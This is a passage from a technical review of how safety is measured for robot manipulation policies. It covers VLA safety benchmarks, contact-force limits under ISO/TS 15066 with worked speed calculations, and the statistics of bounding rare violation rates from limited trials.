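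The rollout continues after a violation, so if the robot lifts the open jar, puts it back, closes it and delivers it, the result is an unsafe success. Every rollout has one of the four outcomes described earlier.

The exact wording of a rule affects which failures it catches. The ordering part can no longer fail once the jar has closed, so it would miss a lid that swings open again in mid-air. "The jar is always closed or on the table" would catch this. None of the rules limits force, so a robot could squeeze the jar far too hard without breaking any of them. Peng and colleagues accept that a safe verdict means only that the robot broke none of the rules they wrote.

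A robot that never touches the jar also satisfies the rule. This was deliberate, because a stricter "until" would require the jar to close eventually and so would count an idle robot as unsafe. But the benchmark therefore has to measure idleness separately.

### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

In ManiGuard, a rollout becomes engaged when any part of the arm first touches a task object. Violations count only from that moment, so an object that was already falling doesn't count against the policy.

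Peng and colleagues first tested three off-the-shelf VLAs. These had no violation in 78 to 83% of rollouts, but they succeeded in fewer than 2%. They violated a rule in 30 to 54% of the rollouts where they touched a task object. Fine-tuning a separate copy of each policy for each family on the safe demonstrations made the policies far more active.

| Policy | Engagement | Violation rate once engaged | Violation rate | Safe success |
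|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π₀.₅, off the shelf | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| π₀.₅, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| π₀, off the shelf | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| π₀, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, off the shelf | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 7.5% |

Because a violation requires engagement, the three rates obey a simple identity:

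violation rate = engagement × violation rate once engaged

For π₀.₅ this gives about 0.41 × 0.54 = 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 afterwards. The policy touched objects twice as often, but its violation rate once engaged fell by more than half, so it violated rules less often overall. SmolVLA's violation rate once engaged also fell, but its overall violation rate more than doubled, from 16.8% to 37.3%, because it touched objects more often. If it had still touched objects in only a third of rollouts, its overall rate would have fallen to about 14%.

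The violation rate once engaged has its own weakness, because it depends on which tasks the robot engages with. No policy violated a rule in any simulated Clutter rollout. Off-the-shelf π₀ has the lowest rate of the three in the table largely because 143 of its 338 engaged rollouts were in Clutter. Without Clutter, its rate would be 51% instead of 30%, and SmolVLA's improvement from fine-tuning would nearly disappear, with a rate of 61% before and 58% after. In Dusty, SmolVLA got much worse after fine-tuning, going from violations in 3 of 24 engaged rollouts to 31 of 61.

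The Clutter family has an even larger effect on the unsafe share of successes. Peng and colleagues report that 6 to 21% of the fine-tuned policies' successes were unsafe, but most of those policies' successes came from Clutter. In the other five families, the unsafe share was 20% for π₀.₅, 52% for π₀, 76% for GR00T N1.6 and 92% for SmolVLA. SmolVLA had only 13 successes in those five families. In Cabinet and Dusty, every policy had a safe success rate below 2%.

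The monitor also records when a violation happens. The off-the-shelf policies and fine-tuned SmolVLA typically violated a rule within the first 5% of the time remaining after they first touched something. In Stack, the median violation by fine-tuned π₀ or π₀.₅ came about a quarter of the way through that time. The timing matters for human supervision because a person can't step in before a violation that happens at first touch.

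### Changing the scene but not the rule

An evaluator can measure how well safety generalises by changing one thing about the task, keeping the safety rule fixed, and measuring the change in safe success. Peng and colleagues made four altered versions of each task by recolouring the main object, rewording the instruction with synonyms, moving the objects, or putting the same tabletop arrangement in a different room. Girstl and colleagues instead moved the forbidden area.

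The table gives each fine-tuned policy's safe success rate on the original tasks and the change in percentage points for each alteration.

| Policy | Original | New colour | New wording | New positions | New room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π₀.₅ | 29.8% | −6.2 | −3.3 | −3.5 | **−8.0** |
| π₀ | 27.0% | −0.5 | −0.3 | **−5.7** | −4.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 15.5% | −1.8 | +0.5 | −1.7 | **−2.5** |
| SmolVLA | 7.5% | −0.8 | **−7.0** | −1.8 | −0.2 |

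Each figure comes from 600 rollouts, so a change of one or two points may be due to chance. The larger changes show that the policies have different weaknesses. SmolVLA lost nearly all its safe successes when the instruction used words like "lift" instead of "pick up", while π₀ was hardly affected.

Safe success can fall simply because a robot has become worse at its task, so Peng and colleagues go too far in saying that the fall directly measures how well safety generalises. The change in wording made SmolVLA less capable, but there is no sign that it made the policy more prone to violating rules. Its safe success and ordinary success both fell by 7.0 points. It still violated a rule in about 42% of engaged rollouts, and its overall violation rate fell because it touched objects less often.

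With the alterations, π₀.₅'s violation rate once engaged rose from 20.9% to between 23% and 26%, depending on the alteration. The increase was clearest in the Jar family when the objects were moved. The number of rollouts with a violation hardly changed, from 30 out of 78 before the move to 27 after. But the robot touched a task object in only 40 rollouts after the move, compared with 77 before, so its violation rate once engaged rose from 39% to 67%. Its safe successes fell from 21 to none. An evaluator looking only at the overall violation rate would have concluded that the move made little difference.

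### More demonstrations and written warnings

If fine-tuning on safe demonstrations helps, more of them might help further. Peng and colleagues tested this with π₀.₅ on two families.

| Demonstrations per task | Clutter: safe success | Cabinet: safe success | Cabinet: violation rate once engaged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 8 | 63.6% | 1.0% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 3.8% | 32.4% |
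| 32 | 78.2% | 1.0% | 41.9% |
| 40 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |

In Clutter, where violations were never a problem, the extra demonstrations helped the robot finish the task. In Cabinet, the first eight demonstrations roughly halved the violation rate once the robot had engaged, and the later changes look like noise. Every policy trained for two passes through its data, so policies with fewer demonstrations also trained for fewer steps. The gains in Clutter may come partly from longer training.

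Peng and colleagues suggest that Cabinet needs different demonstrations. The existing ones are all safe successes, so they contain little about what to do when an object starts to tip. This explanation is plausible because imitation policies generally do badly in states that no demonstration covers. But Cabinet is also the longest family, with four stages, and the policies might fail at it even with demonstrations of recovery. Training on such demonstrations would show whether they help.

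Another experiment added the safety rule to the instructions in both training and testing. In Jar, a plain-English version reduced π₀.₅'s violations from 30 to 20 out of 78 rollouts, but safe successes also fell slightly, from 21 to 19. In Stack, safe successes rose from 17 to 19 out of 84, but violations also rose, from 21 to 30. Writing the rule as a logical formula was less effective than plain English in Jar for all three policies tested. These results suggest that a policy can respond to a written rule without reliably following it.

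### Simulated and physical violations

Peng and colleagues ran three of the fine-tuned policies on a physical arm, using one Clutter scene and a shortened Cabinet task that ended once the drawer was open and its path clear. They ran 30 rollouts of each policy per scene under the original conditions and 30 with either a different-looking target or moved objects. They then compared these results with those from the same tests in simulation, across the twelve combinations of policy, scene and condition.

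The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Simulated and physical tests ranked the policies in the same order by safe success in every scene and condition. The simulator therefore seems useful for choosing between these policies, but it could not predict how often they would do something unsafe.

In Clutter, the simulated robot had no violations in 180 rollouts, while the physical robot had 57 in 180, all but four of them under altered conditions. Changing the target's appearance or moving the objects barely affected π₀.₅'s physical success, which went from 26 out of 30 to 27, but its safe success fell from 26 to 13. This policy would have scored very well on a conventional generalisation test.

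The simulator may make objects too hard to knock over, but part of the gap could come from the scoring. The monitor counts an object in Clutter as toppled only if it tilts by more than 45°, and as dropped only if it reaches the floor. A human operator judged the physical rollouts and may have been stricter. Having the same operator judge videos of the simulated rollouts would help separate these explanations. Each family had only one physical scene, so the results may also depend on the particular objects.

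### Hazards before, during and after the action

A violation rate doesn't show what kind of mistake the robot made. In SafeStage, Luo and colleagues group 97 tasks by the point at which safety should first change the robot's behaviour:

- **Before the action (27 tasks).** The scene already contains a hazard, such as the bottle resting on the coffee can. A violation occurs if the robot starts to move the can before it has dealt with the bottle. Merely grasping the can is allowed, unless that already makes the bottle unstable.
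- **During the action (40 tasks).** The robot might have to carry a dumbbell past a pair of glasses with enough clearance.
- **After the action (30 tasks).** An orange may roll off its plate after the robot lets go. The simulator runs for another five seconds with the robot still, so that such delayed events count.

Luo and colleagues kept a task only if they could complete it safely and an obvious unsafe method triggered a violation. They also compared the program's verdicts with people's judgements of 240 videos. The viewers reported about 96% of the violations that the program flagged, and the program flagged about 99% of those that the viewers reported. The viewers could have missed brief contacts, so this comparison checks for obvious errors more than small ones.

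The results below combine four policies with ordinary instructions.

| Hazard | Success | Safe success | Violation rate | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the action | 30.5% | 3.8% | 91.8% | 87% |
| During the action | 34.8% | 17.1% | 67.9% | 51% |
| After the action | 35.2% | 5.6% | 52.1% | 84% |

The policies nearly always moved the target without first dealing with an existing hazard. Tasks where the hazard comes after the action had the lowest violation rate, but 84% of successes on those tasks were unsafe, compared with about 35% of failures. Failures were probably safer because a robot that never gets a bottle to a shelf can't leave it balanced on the edge. Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with failures more likely to contain a violation. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate on these tasks, 39.3%, but it succeeded in only 10.6% of rollouts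 across the whole benchmark.

Separating the stages also shows differences that can't be seen in the overall success rate. DreamZero, which predicts future images as well as actions, succeeded less often than π₀.₅ (30.9% compared with 41.3%) but had nearly as many safe successes. It also had the lowest violation rate during the action. SafeStage checks for only one kind of hazard in each task, so if a robot removes the bottle correctly and then hits a vase, the score won't reflect the collision.

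Luo and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help policies that had no special safety training. A general request to act safely barely changed safe success, which rose from 9.8% to 10.1%. A specific warning, such as an instruction not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe, reduced safe success to 5.9%. Success fell from 33.7% to 22.0%, and the violation rate during the action rose from 67.9% to 77.9%. Perhaps the policies handled the longer instructions poorly because those instructions mention extra objects and steps. In ManiGuard, where policies trained on the written rules, the effects were mixed but less damaging.

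### Costs, damage and stricter success rules

ManiGuard and SafeStage label each rollout safe or unsafe. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up a cost over the episode. The paper, which is separate from Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench, presents a constrained training method with its own test tasks. In these tasks, a mobile robot has to find objects, pick them up, or do both in simulated homes that contain tight corners, fragile items, dangerous equipment and objects close to falling.

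Some violations add 1 to the total cost for every step they last, while those that involve a sequence of events add 1 only once. A robot that bumps against a corner for ten steps can therefore have a cost of 10, while one that knocks a knife off a table has a cost of 1. The total is useful for comparing policies on the same tasks, but it measures harm poorly.

On the task of finding and picking up an object, *SafeVLA* had an average cost of 8.1 and a success rate of 63.7%. FLaRe, which fine-tunes a policy without safety constraints, had a cost of 43.4 and a success rate of 60.5%. The paper's headline figure, an 83.58% reduction in cost, matches the reduction in total cost across its three tasks. Almost 70% of FLaRe's total comes from the find-and-pick-up task, so the figure mostly reflects the improvement on that task. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a later training method, reports an average cost 57%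 below *SafeVLA*'s across five benchmarks.

*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers safety as one of four areas, alongside distractions, unfamiliar combinations of tasks, and long sequences of actions. Its leaderboard shows cumulative cost beside success for the safety tasks, but only success for the others. A policy that acted unsafely in an unfamiliar scene could therefore still score well on generalisation. Later work can omit even the safety costs. *LoopVLA* (2026), for example, used the benchmark's easiest level and summarised performance as average success across all the suites, including the safety ones.

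Benchmarks can also measure damage. OopsieVerse, a 2026 benchmark by Balaji and colleagues, gives each object a health level that falls with mechanical, thermal or fluid damage, according to Luo and colleagues. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a damage score shows how severe the harm is. But it depends on how well the simulator models each material, and it would not normally count a near miss. For example, a dumbbell that passes just above a pair of glasses violates SafeStage's clearance rule but does no damage.

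A benchmark can also make safety part of its definition of success. According to Luo and colleagues, LIBERO-Safety (Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes safe grasping, avoiding collisions and refusing unsafe instructions. A conventional success rule would count carrying out an unsafe instruction as a success, when the robot should have refused. For ordinary tasks, a rule that requires both task completion and safety has the same drawback as the safe success rate, because it scores harmful and harmless failures alike.

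These scores can't be converted into one another. Suppose a robot delivers a mug but leans against a vase for 12 steps on the way, without toppling it. The rollout is a safe success under a rule that forbids only toppling and dropping, but a failure under a success rule that forbids contact. Its cost is 12 if each step of contact adds 1, and its damage score depends on how hard the robot pressed.

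π₀.₅ had a violation rate of 22% in ManiGuard before fine-tuning, about 49% in Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests, and about 75% in SafeStage with the general safety reminder. The tasks and rules don't explain all of this variation, because the three studies also used different versions of the policy. Running one version on all the tasks and scoring every recorded rollout under each set of rules would show how much the tasks and rules explain.

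## Physical trials, contact forces and people's judgement

A simulator can only approximate the friction, sensor noise and joint wear that affect a physical robot. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the gap between simulation and reality is especially wide for sticking and sliding contact, tight clearances and soft materials. These conditions also determine contact forces, so hardware trials give the most direct evidence about those forces.

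In physical trials, someone has to reset the scene after each run, so researchers typically manage tens of rollouts, where a simulator could run thousands. Researchers also cannot test the most dangerous cases, such as a robot pressing against a volunteer's throat. A simulator computes every contact force, but many robots lack the sensors to measure them, and a cheap arm may be unable to measure any.

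*FRAME* (Wagh and Rudrasamudram, 2026) provides software for more than 15 metrics of task performance, trajectory quality, safety and efficiency. The safety metrics are collision rate, proximity to obstacles and a risk factor. The paper evaluates two VLAs, SmolVLA and π₀, on a physical arm, but leaves the use of the safety metrics on hardware to later work because they need contact or proximity sensors.

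The physical trials of SafeVLA-Bench and ManiGuard relied on people to spot violations, either on video or during the run. A person can see a glass fall over, but not whether the gripper squeezed it with 10 N or 100 N.

### Scoring a trial by hand

Evaluators' expectations can affect how they score a policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a behaviour write the success criteria in advance and that someone else apply them. They also recommend that the evaluator alternate between policies within one session without knowing which is running. The evaluator can put objects back in the same place by overlaying a reference photo on the camera image. In their shirt-folding tests, two policies always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing mainly on the easy arrangements would have made either policy look much better.

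The evaluator also answers a list of yes-or-no questions during each run. In one task, a two-armed robot picks up two spatulas, flips a pancake and serves it on a plate.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Completed the task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Collided with anything | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |

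Policy C succeeded in only 17% of trials, but it never hit anything. Unlike an idle policy, it had many opportunities to collide, because it flipped the pancake every time. B's two collisions are weak evidence that it is less safe than A. If both policies were equally likely to collide, both collisions would still occur in B's trials about 23% of the time. The totals also don't show whether B's collisions happened in successful runs, so B could have had between 9 and 11 safe successes.

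Kress-Gazit and colleagues' full worked evaluation compares two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. Each policy ran twice from each of ten starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14, but their failures differed. Six of A's seven failures were failed grasps or early drops, while in all six of B's failures the robot picked up the bar but didn't put it on the tray. Neither kind of failure matters much with an energy bar, but A's would probably be more dangerous with a cup of hot coffee.

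The evaluation also covers smoothness and the height of each grasp, but it does not treat collisions with other items as failures or report how many occurred. The 13 and 14 successes could therefore include unsafe ones.

### Measures of contact

An evaluator can use a force sensor to measure how severe each contact was. Let F(t) be the contact force at time t and v(t) the robot's velocity.

- Peak force is the largest value of F(t) during the run.
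- Mean force is the average while the robot is in contact.
- Force-tracking error is the typical difference between F(t) and a target force. It suits tasks such as polishing and massage, where too little force is also a failure.
- Speed just before contact largely determines how hard the first impact is.
- Injected energy is ∫F·v dt, the work that the robot does on whatever it touches.
- Stability concerns whether the robot's motion and forces settle after a disturbance or keep growing.

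Mean force can hide a dangerous spike, just as an average prediction error can hide a rare large one.

A passive robot never puts out more energy than it has received or stored, so it can't become unstable by driving an oscillation that keeps growing. Some controllers enforce this with an "energy tank", a budget that limits how much energy the robot can put into its surroundings. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a stable controller can still exceed a force limit while returning a robot to its target after a disturbance. An evaluator should therefore report the peak force during the recovery as well as whether the robot recovered.

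A force sensor also lets researchers define a collision in tasks that require contact. Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, used reinforcement learning to train a physical arm on assembly tasks. They allowed contact but counted a collision whenever the force in any direction exceeded a set maximum. The collision count depends on that maximum and leaves out how long the contact lasted. *NeuronsGym* (2023) compares collision counts with its own safety score on four navigation trajectories, including two in which the robot slides along an obstacle. The count and the score did not always agree, as one would expect if a long slide can count as a single collision.

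### How fast a robot may move near a person

The usual reference for contact with people is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It sets force and pressure limits for each of 29 regions of the body, and distinguishes brief contact, such as a bump, from sustained contact, such as a hand trapped against a table. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that.

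The specification relates these limits to speed with a simple model in which the body part is a spring of stiffness k. Suppose a robot with effective mass m_R hits a body part with effective mass m_H at relative speed v.

1. The two masses act like a single mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.
2. The energy that the impact has to absorb is ½μv².
3. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
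4. Setting these equal gives F = v√(μk).

The force therefore stays below F_max if

v ≤ (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

A robot may move faster if it is lighter, if the tissue is softer, or if the body part is free to move away.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, apply this formula to a UR10e, a common industrial arm, moving down towards a hand on a table. The arm's moving parts weigh about 30 kg, and the specification counts half of this plus any load, so m_R is 15 kg. The stiffness k is 75,000 N/m. The table stops the hand from moving away, which is like giving it infinite mass, so 1/m_H is zero. The sustained limit then gives

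v ≤ (140 / √75,000) × √(1/15) ≈ 0.13 m/s

For brief contact, the 280 N limit doubles the allowed speed to 0.26 m/s. These speeds are low mostly because the hand is trapped. If the hand were free to move and had an effective mass of 1 kg, the limit for brief contact would allow about 1.06 m/s. The load matters less. If the robot picked up a 5 kg object, the speed allowed for sustained contact would fall from 0.13 to 0.11 m/s.

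### What measured impacts show

Svarny and colleagues then checked the formula by driving the UR10e and a lighter KUKA arm down onto a force gauge 934 times, at various speeds, heights and distances from the base. The forces varied by more than 100% across the workspace and were highest close to the base and near the table.

The specification's formula predicts a force of about 318 N for the UR10e at 0.30 m/s, regardless of position. At the same speed, the model that Svarny and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives about 450 N at a point 0.61 m from the base and 0.14 m above it, but about 240 N at 0.8 m from the base and 0.4 m above it. Near the base, even the permitted speed of 0.26 m/s would produce about 400 N, well above the 280 N limit.

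The two arms also behaved differently after impact. The UR10e's controller made it bounce back immediately, so the contact was brief even though a hand there could have been trapped. The KUKA kept oscillating against the gauge, so the sustained limit would apply to it. Svarny and colleagues conclude that at the farther point the UR10e could safely move at 0.36 m/s, almost three times the 0.13 m/s from the formula.

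This is probably too optimistic, because their own model allows only about 0.32 m/s once the 10% safety margin they suggest is added to the predicted forces. For sustained contact, the margin lowers their proposed speed from 0.16 to just under 0.14 m/s, hardly more than the formula allows. Both sustained-contact speeds are below the slowest speed they tested, 0.20 m/s. They don't expect the model to carry over to other robots, directions of impact or arm postures, so each new set-up needs its own measurements.

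Force gauge readings can also need correction, because the spring in the gauge may be stiffer or softer than the body part it represents. IFA, a German institute for occupational safety, publishes a guideline for converting the readings. In the simple model above, force is proportional to √k, so the force on a trapped body part one third as stiff as the gauge would be about 58% of the measured force.

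### Why a force limit does not certify a learned policy

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has since moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. One annex contains the contact limits and another the methods for validating them. Both annexes are "informative", meaning they offer guidance rather than requirements, but the main text has its own clause on verifying biomechanical limits. ISO's catalogue page (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard.

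Under ISO 10218-2, only a complete application, which includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces and the task program, can be validated for work alongside people, and the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". With a conventional program, an engineer knows the robot's path and can measure the force wherever it might trap a hand. But a learned policy may take a different path each time, and retraining it changes the task program, so measurements at a few points on one path may not cover later paths.

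The safety of a contact also depends on the object in the gripper. DGUV (2019), the German Social Accident Insurance, explains that ISO/TS 15066 uses force limits to assess blunt surfaces and pressure limits to assess semi-sharp ones. A force of 140 N over 10 cm² gives a pressure of 14 N/cm², but the same force on 0.1 cm² gives 1,400 N/cm². Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, who asked whether a force-limited robot would be acceptable if it were holding a knife. A general-purpose policy might pick up a sponge in one rollout and a knife in the next.

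Even a perfectly enforced force limit would leave many aspects of safety untested. It restricts how hard the robot hits somebody but not how often, and a force that is harmless to a hand can break a glass. ISO 10218-2 also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it wouldn't cover a robot in a home kitchen, where many VLA benchmarks are set.

A more promising approach is to enforce the limit outside the policy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish semantic safety, which is about choosing a sensible plan, from physical contact safety, which covers force, speed and where contact occurs. They argue that in current VLA systems, a separate low-level controller has to provide physical contact safety. Suppose someone tells a robot to wipe a table without pressing on a cup, and the VLA mistakes the cup for part of the table. The plan is wrong, but a force limiter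 could still keep the robot from pressing hard enough to break the cup.

Such a limiter has to react quickly. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues' safety layer checks each command before the arm moves, and holds the arm still if the commanded position is out of reach or would require a joint to move too fast. Its force check can only end the episode after the force has exceeded the limit. Their policy chose an action 20 times a second, while the force controller ran 500 times a second. At 0.13 m/s, an arm moves 6.5 mm between the policy's decisions and 0.26 mm between the controller's updates. Pressing those distances into a surface with the stiffness used above would take about 490 N and 20 N respectively.

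An evaluator should therefore report both the peak force with the limiter on and how often the limiter intervened. A policy that triggers the limiter in every rollout is less safe than one that rarely triggers it, even if both have the same peak force, because the first policy depends entirely on a single safeguard.

### Stopping before contact

A robot can also avoid contact by slowing down as it approaches a person. In the simplest version, a robot that needs time T to stop must keep its speed below d/T, where d is its distance from the person. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a robot 15 cm away must stay below 0.5 m/s.

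*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a closely related measure for obstacles in homes. It divides the robot's speed by its distance from the obstacle and takes the mean and maximum of this ratio while the robot is within 1.25 m. It also reports the share of tasks in which the robot reaches the goal without a collision. The ratio helps identify near misses among collision-free runs. For example, a robot that passes 10 cm from a vase at 0.5 m/s has a ratio of 5 per second. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, any ratio above about 3.3 per second means that the robot couldn't have stopped in time if it had been heading straight for the vase.

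The measure is conservative for a robot that moves past an obstacle rather than towards it. It is most useful for comparing how a robot behaves near different obstacles. The benchmark assigns obstacles to three levels of caution, and a careful robot should keep farther from high-caution obstacles and pass them more slowly and smoothly.

### Disturbances and sensor noise

A policy that is gentle under ideal conditions may press much harder when something goes slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing robots under controlled disturbances. Researchers have pushed a bathing-assistance robot off its path to see whether its controller would bring it back, added noise to robots' observations or actions, and placed clutter or new backgrounds in their cameras' view.

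The most informative design is to run each starting arrangement with and without the disturbance and compare success, violations and peak force separately. Success alone can be misleading, as it was for π₀.₅ in ManiGuard's robot trials. A policy that freezes when disturbed might have very few violations, so whether it engages with the task matters here too.

The disturbances in a test should match the size of those the robot will face in use. If a camera can shift by 2 cm when somebody bumps the table, a test with 2 mm of position noise is nearly useless. A test with 20 cm of noise might make every policy fail, and then it can't separate good policies from bad ones.

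### Pain, comfort and trust

Force limits for contact with people depend on what people report. According to Control Design, the University of Mainz tested 100 people on 29 body regions to find the force or pressure at which pain begins. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested the effects of impacts and pinching on more than 100 people, using a pendulum and an algometer, a device that presses on the skin with a measured force. The institute used their responses to calculate limits for all 29 body parts listed in ISO/TS 15066.

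Svarny and colleagues cite research that found large differences in pain thresholds between people, and lower thresholds than those in ISO/TS 15066, although they add that many consider the existing limits too strict. Causing injury usually takes more force than causing pain. A robot that stays within the limits could still hurt someone who is unusually sensitive, and one that exceeds them slightly may cause no injury.

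Perceived safety is broader and covers whether people trust the robot, feel comfortable near it and can predict what it will do. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, as in the robot-assisted dressing experiment. It makes sense to ask about each of these separately, because someone might trust a robot not to hurt them and still find its movements unpleasant.

A robot can seem either less safe or safer than measurements indicate. A robot that rushes towards somebody's face and reliably stops 20 cm away exerts no contact force, but most people would hate it. A slow, smooth robot may seem safe while it carries a knife at chest height. Trust can also grow faster than the evidence for it. After ten uneventful sessions, a person may feel safe with a robot that causes an injury once in a thousand sessions.

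How smoothly a robot moves may affect how people feel around it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that pushed a bowl. In one run, it finished smoothly in four seconds. In another, it waved the arm back and forth above the bowl before touching it and took 15 seconds. Both runs succeeded, but the second would probably make a bystander more nervous. The researchers measured smoothness with SPARC, a score that is more negative for jerkier motion. The first run scored −2.72 and the second −11.13.

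Perceived safety also affects physical safety. A frightened person may jerk away and hit something else, while an overconfident one may reach into the robot's path. But questionnaire scores can't replace force measurements, because people can't feel the force of an impact before it happens.

### What to report

Zhang and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of safe learning for contact-rich tasks report at least success, constraint violations, the severity of those violations, efficiency, and the variation in results between training seeds or repeated runs. A seed is the number that determines the random choices made in training. If three seeds produce policies with peak forces of 20, 25 and 180 N, the average of 75 N is not close to any of them and doesn't show that the third policy may be dangerous.

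Measures of severity should include a physical quantity where possible, such as peak force or injected energy. Researchers should also disclose how they tuned their method, including how many seeds they used and which settings they tried, and test it under conditions they didn't use for tuning. Otherwise a method may look safer because its developers put more effort into tuning it.

The survey also recommends presenting results at three levels of detail. Global results are summary numbers, such as the maximum force or the total number of violations. Variational results show how a measure changes across many runs, as in a learning curve or a plot of success against force. Exemplar results show details of a single run, such as the force at each moment.

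Svarny and colleagues' impact tests show why overall results, plots and individual force traces are all useful. Overall, forces vary by more than 100% across the workspace. Plots of force against distance and height show where the robot hits hardest. Only the force traces of individual impacts show that the UR10e bounces back while the KUKA keeps pressing, which determines whether the limit for the back of the hand is 280 N or 140 N.

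## Rare failures, the number of trials and records from deployment

Fifty trials are usually enough to tell a policy that succeeds a third of the time from one that succeeds two thirds of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for success rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. The 95% interval extends about 1/√n on either side of the measured rate, where n is the number of trials. For 50 trials, that is 14 percentage points.

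An evaluator can learn very little about rare violations from the same 50 trials. If a policy violates a constraint once in 100 trials on average, the evaluator has a 61% chance of seeing no violations. If it does so once in 1,000 trials, the chance is 95%.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

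(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, n trials would produce at least one violation more than 95% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

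| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Rule of three |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Fifty trials without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 5.8%. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day would have more than one violation a day. In the pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the policy that never collided in 23 trials could have a true collision rate of up to 12%.

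One violation in 50 trials raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 5.8% to 9.1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 4,740 trials with one violation, compared with 2,995 with none.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. For true violation rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

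The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 80 trials per policy, 2% from 4% about 1,140, and 0.2% from 0.4% about 11,700, although one policy is twice as dangerous as the other in all three cases.

### When the trials mislead

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the robot. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. They warn against running trials until enough of them turn out well, and against letting conditions change during a test, as when the sun sets.

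Selective reporting can easily produce a record without violations. A policy that commits a violation in 5.8% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 50 trials without one. If an evaluator runs up to ten batches of 50 trials and publishes the first batch without a violation, the chance of finding such a batch is about 40%.

Repeating the same few starting arrangements is a less obvious problem. In one of Snyder and colleagues' experiments, a robot folded a towel ten times from each of five arrangements. This is a reasonable way to compare two policies on those arrangements. But if a policy always behaves the same way from the same start, 50 trials without a failure from five randomly chosen arrangements provide only as much evidence as five independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 45% instead of 5.8%.

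A bound also applies only to the conditions that the evaluator sampled. In ManiGuard's Clutter scene, three policies had no violations in 180 simulated rollouts, which puts the upper bound on their average violation rate at 1.7%, but the rate on the physical robot was 32%. Retraining causes a similar problem, because the old policy's violation-free results don't automatically apply to the new one.

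### Bounds and sequential tests for robot policies

Vincent and colleagues developed their bounds for behaviour cloning, where evaluators often have fewer than 50 rollouts. They tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, with unfamiliar objects on the table. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts when another object was also red, and in 38 of 50 when none was. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds on its success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%. Someone who needs a 60% success rate could therefore use the policy only when no other object is red.

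For n trials without a violation, the standard Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Vincent and colleagues use a tighter bound, which adds a random number U between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. If success means no violation, this replaces 0.05 with 0.05/(1 − U) for a clean record. With 50 clean trials, the upper bound is 5.8% if U is 0 and 4.5% if U is 0.5. If U is above 0.95, the bound is zero, so one clean record in 20 would lead the evaluator to claim that violations never happen. The method still has the promised error rate over repeated use, but the standard bound is better for safety claims.

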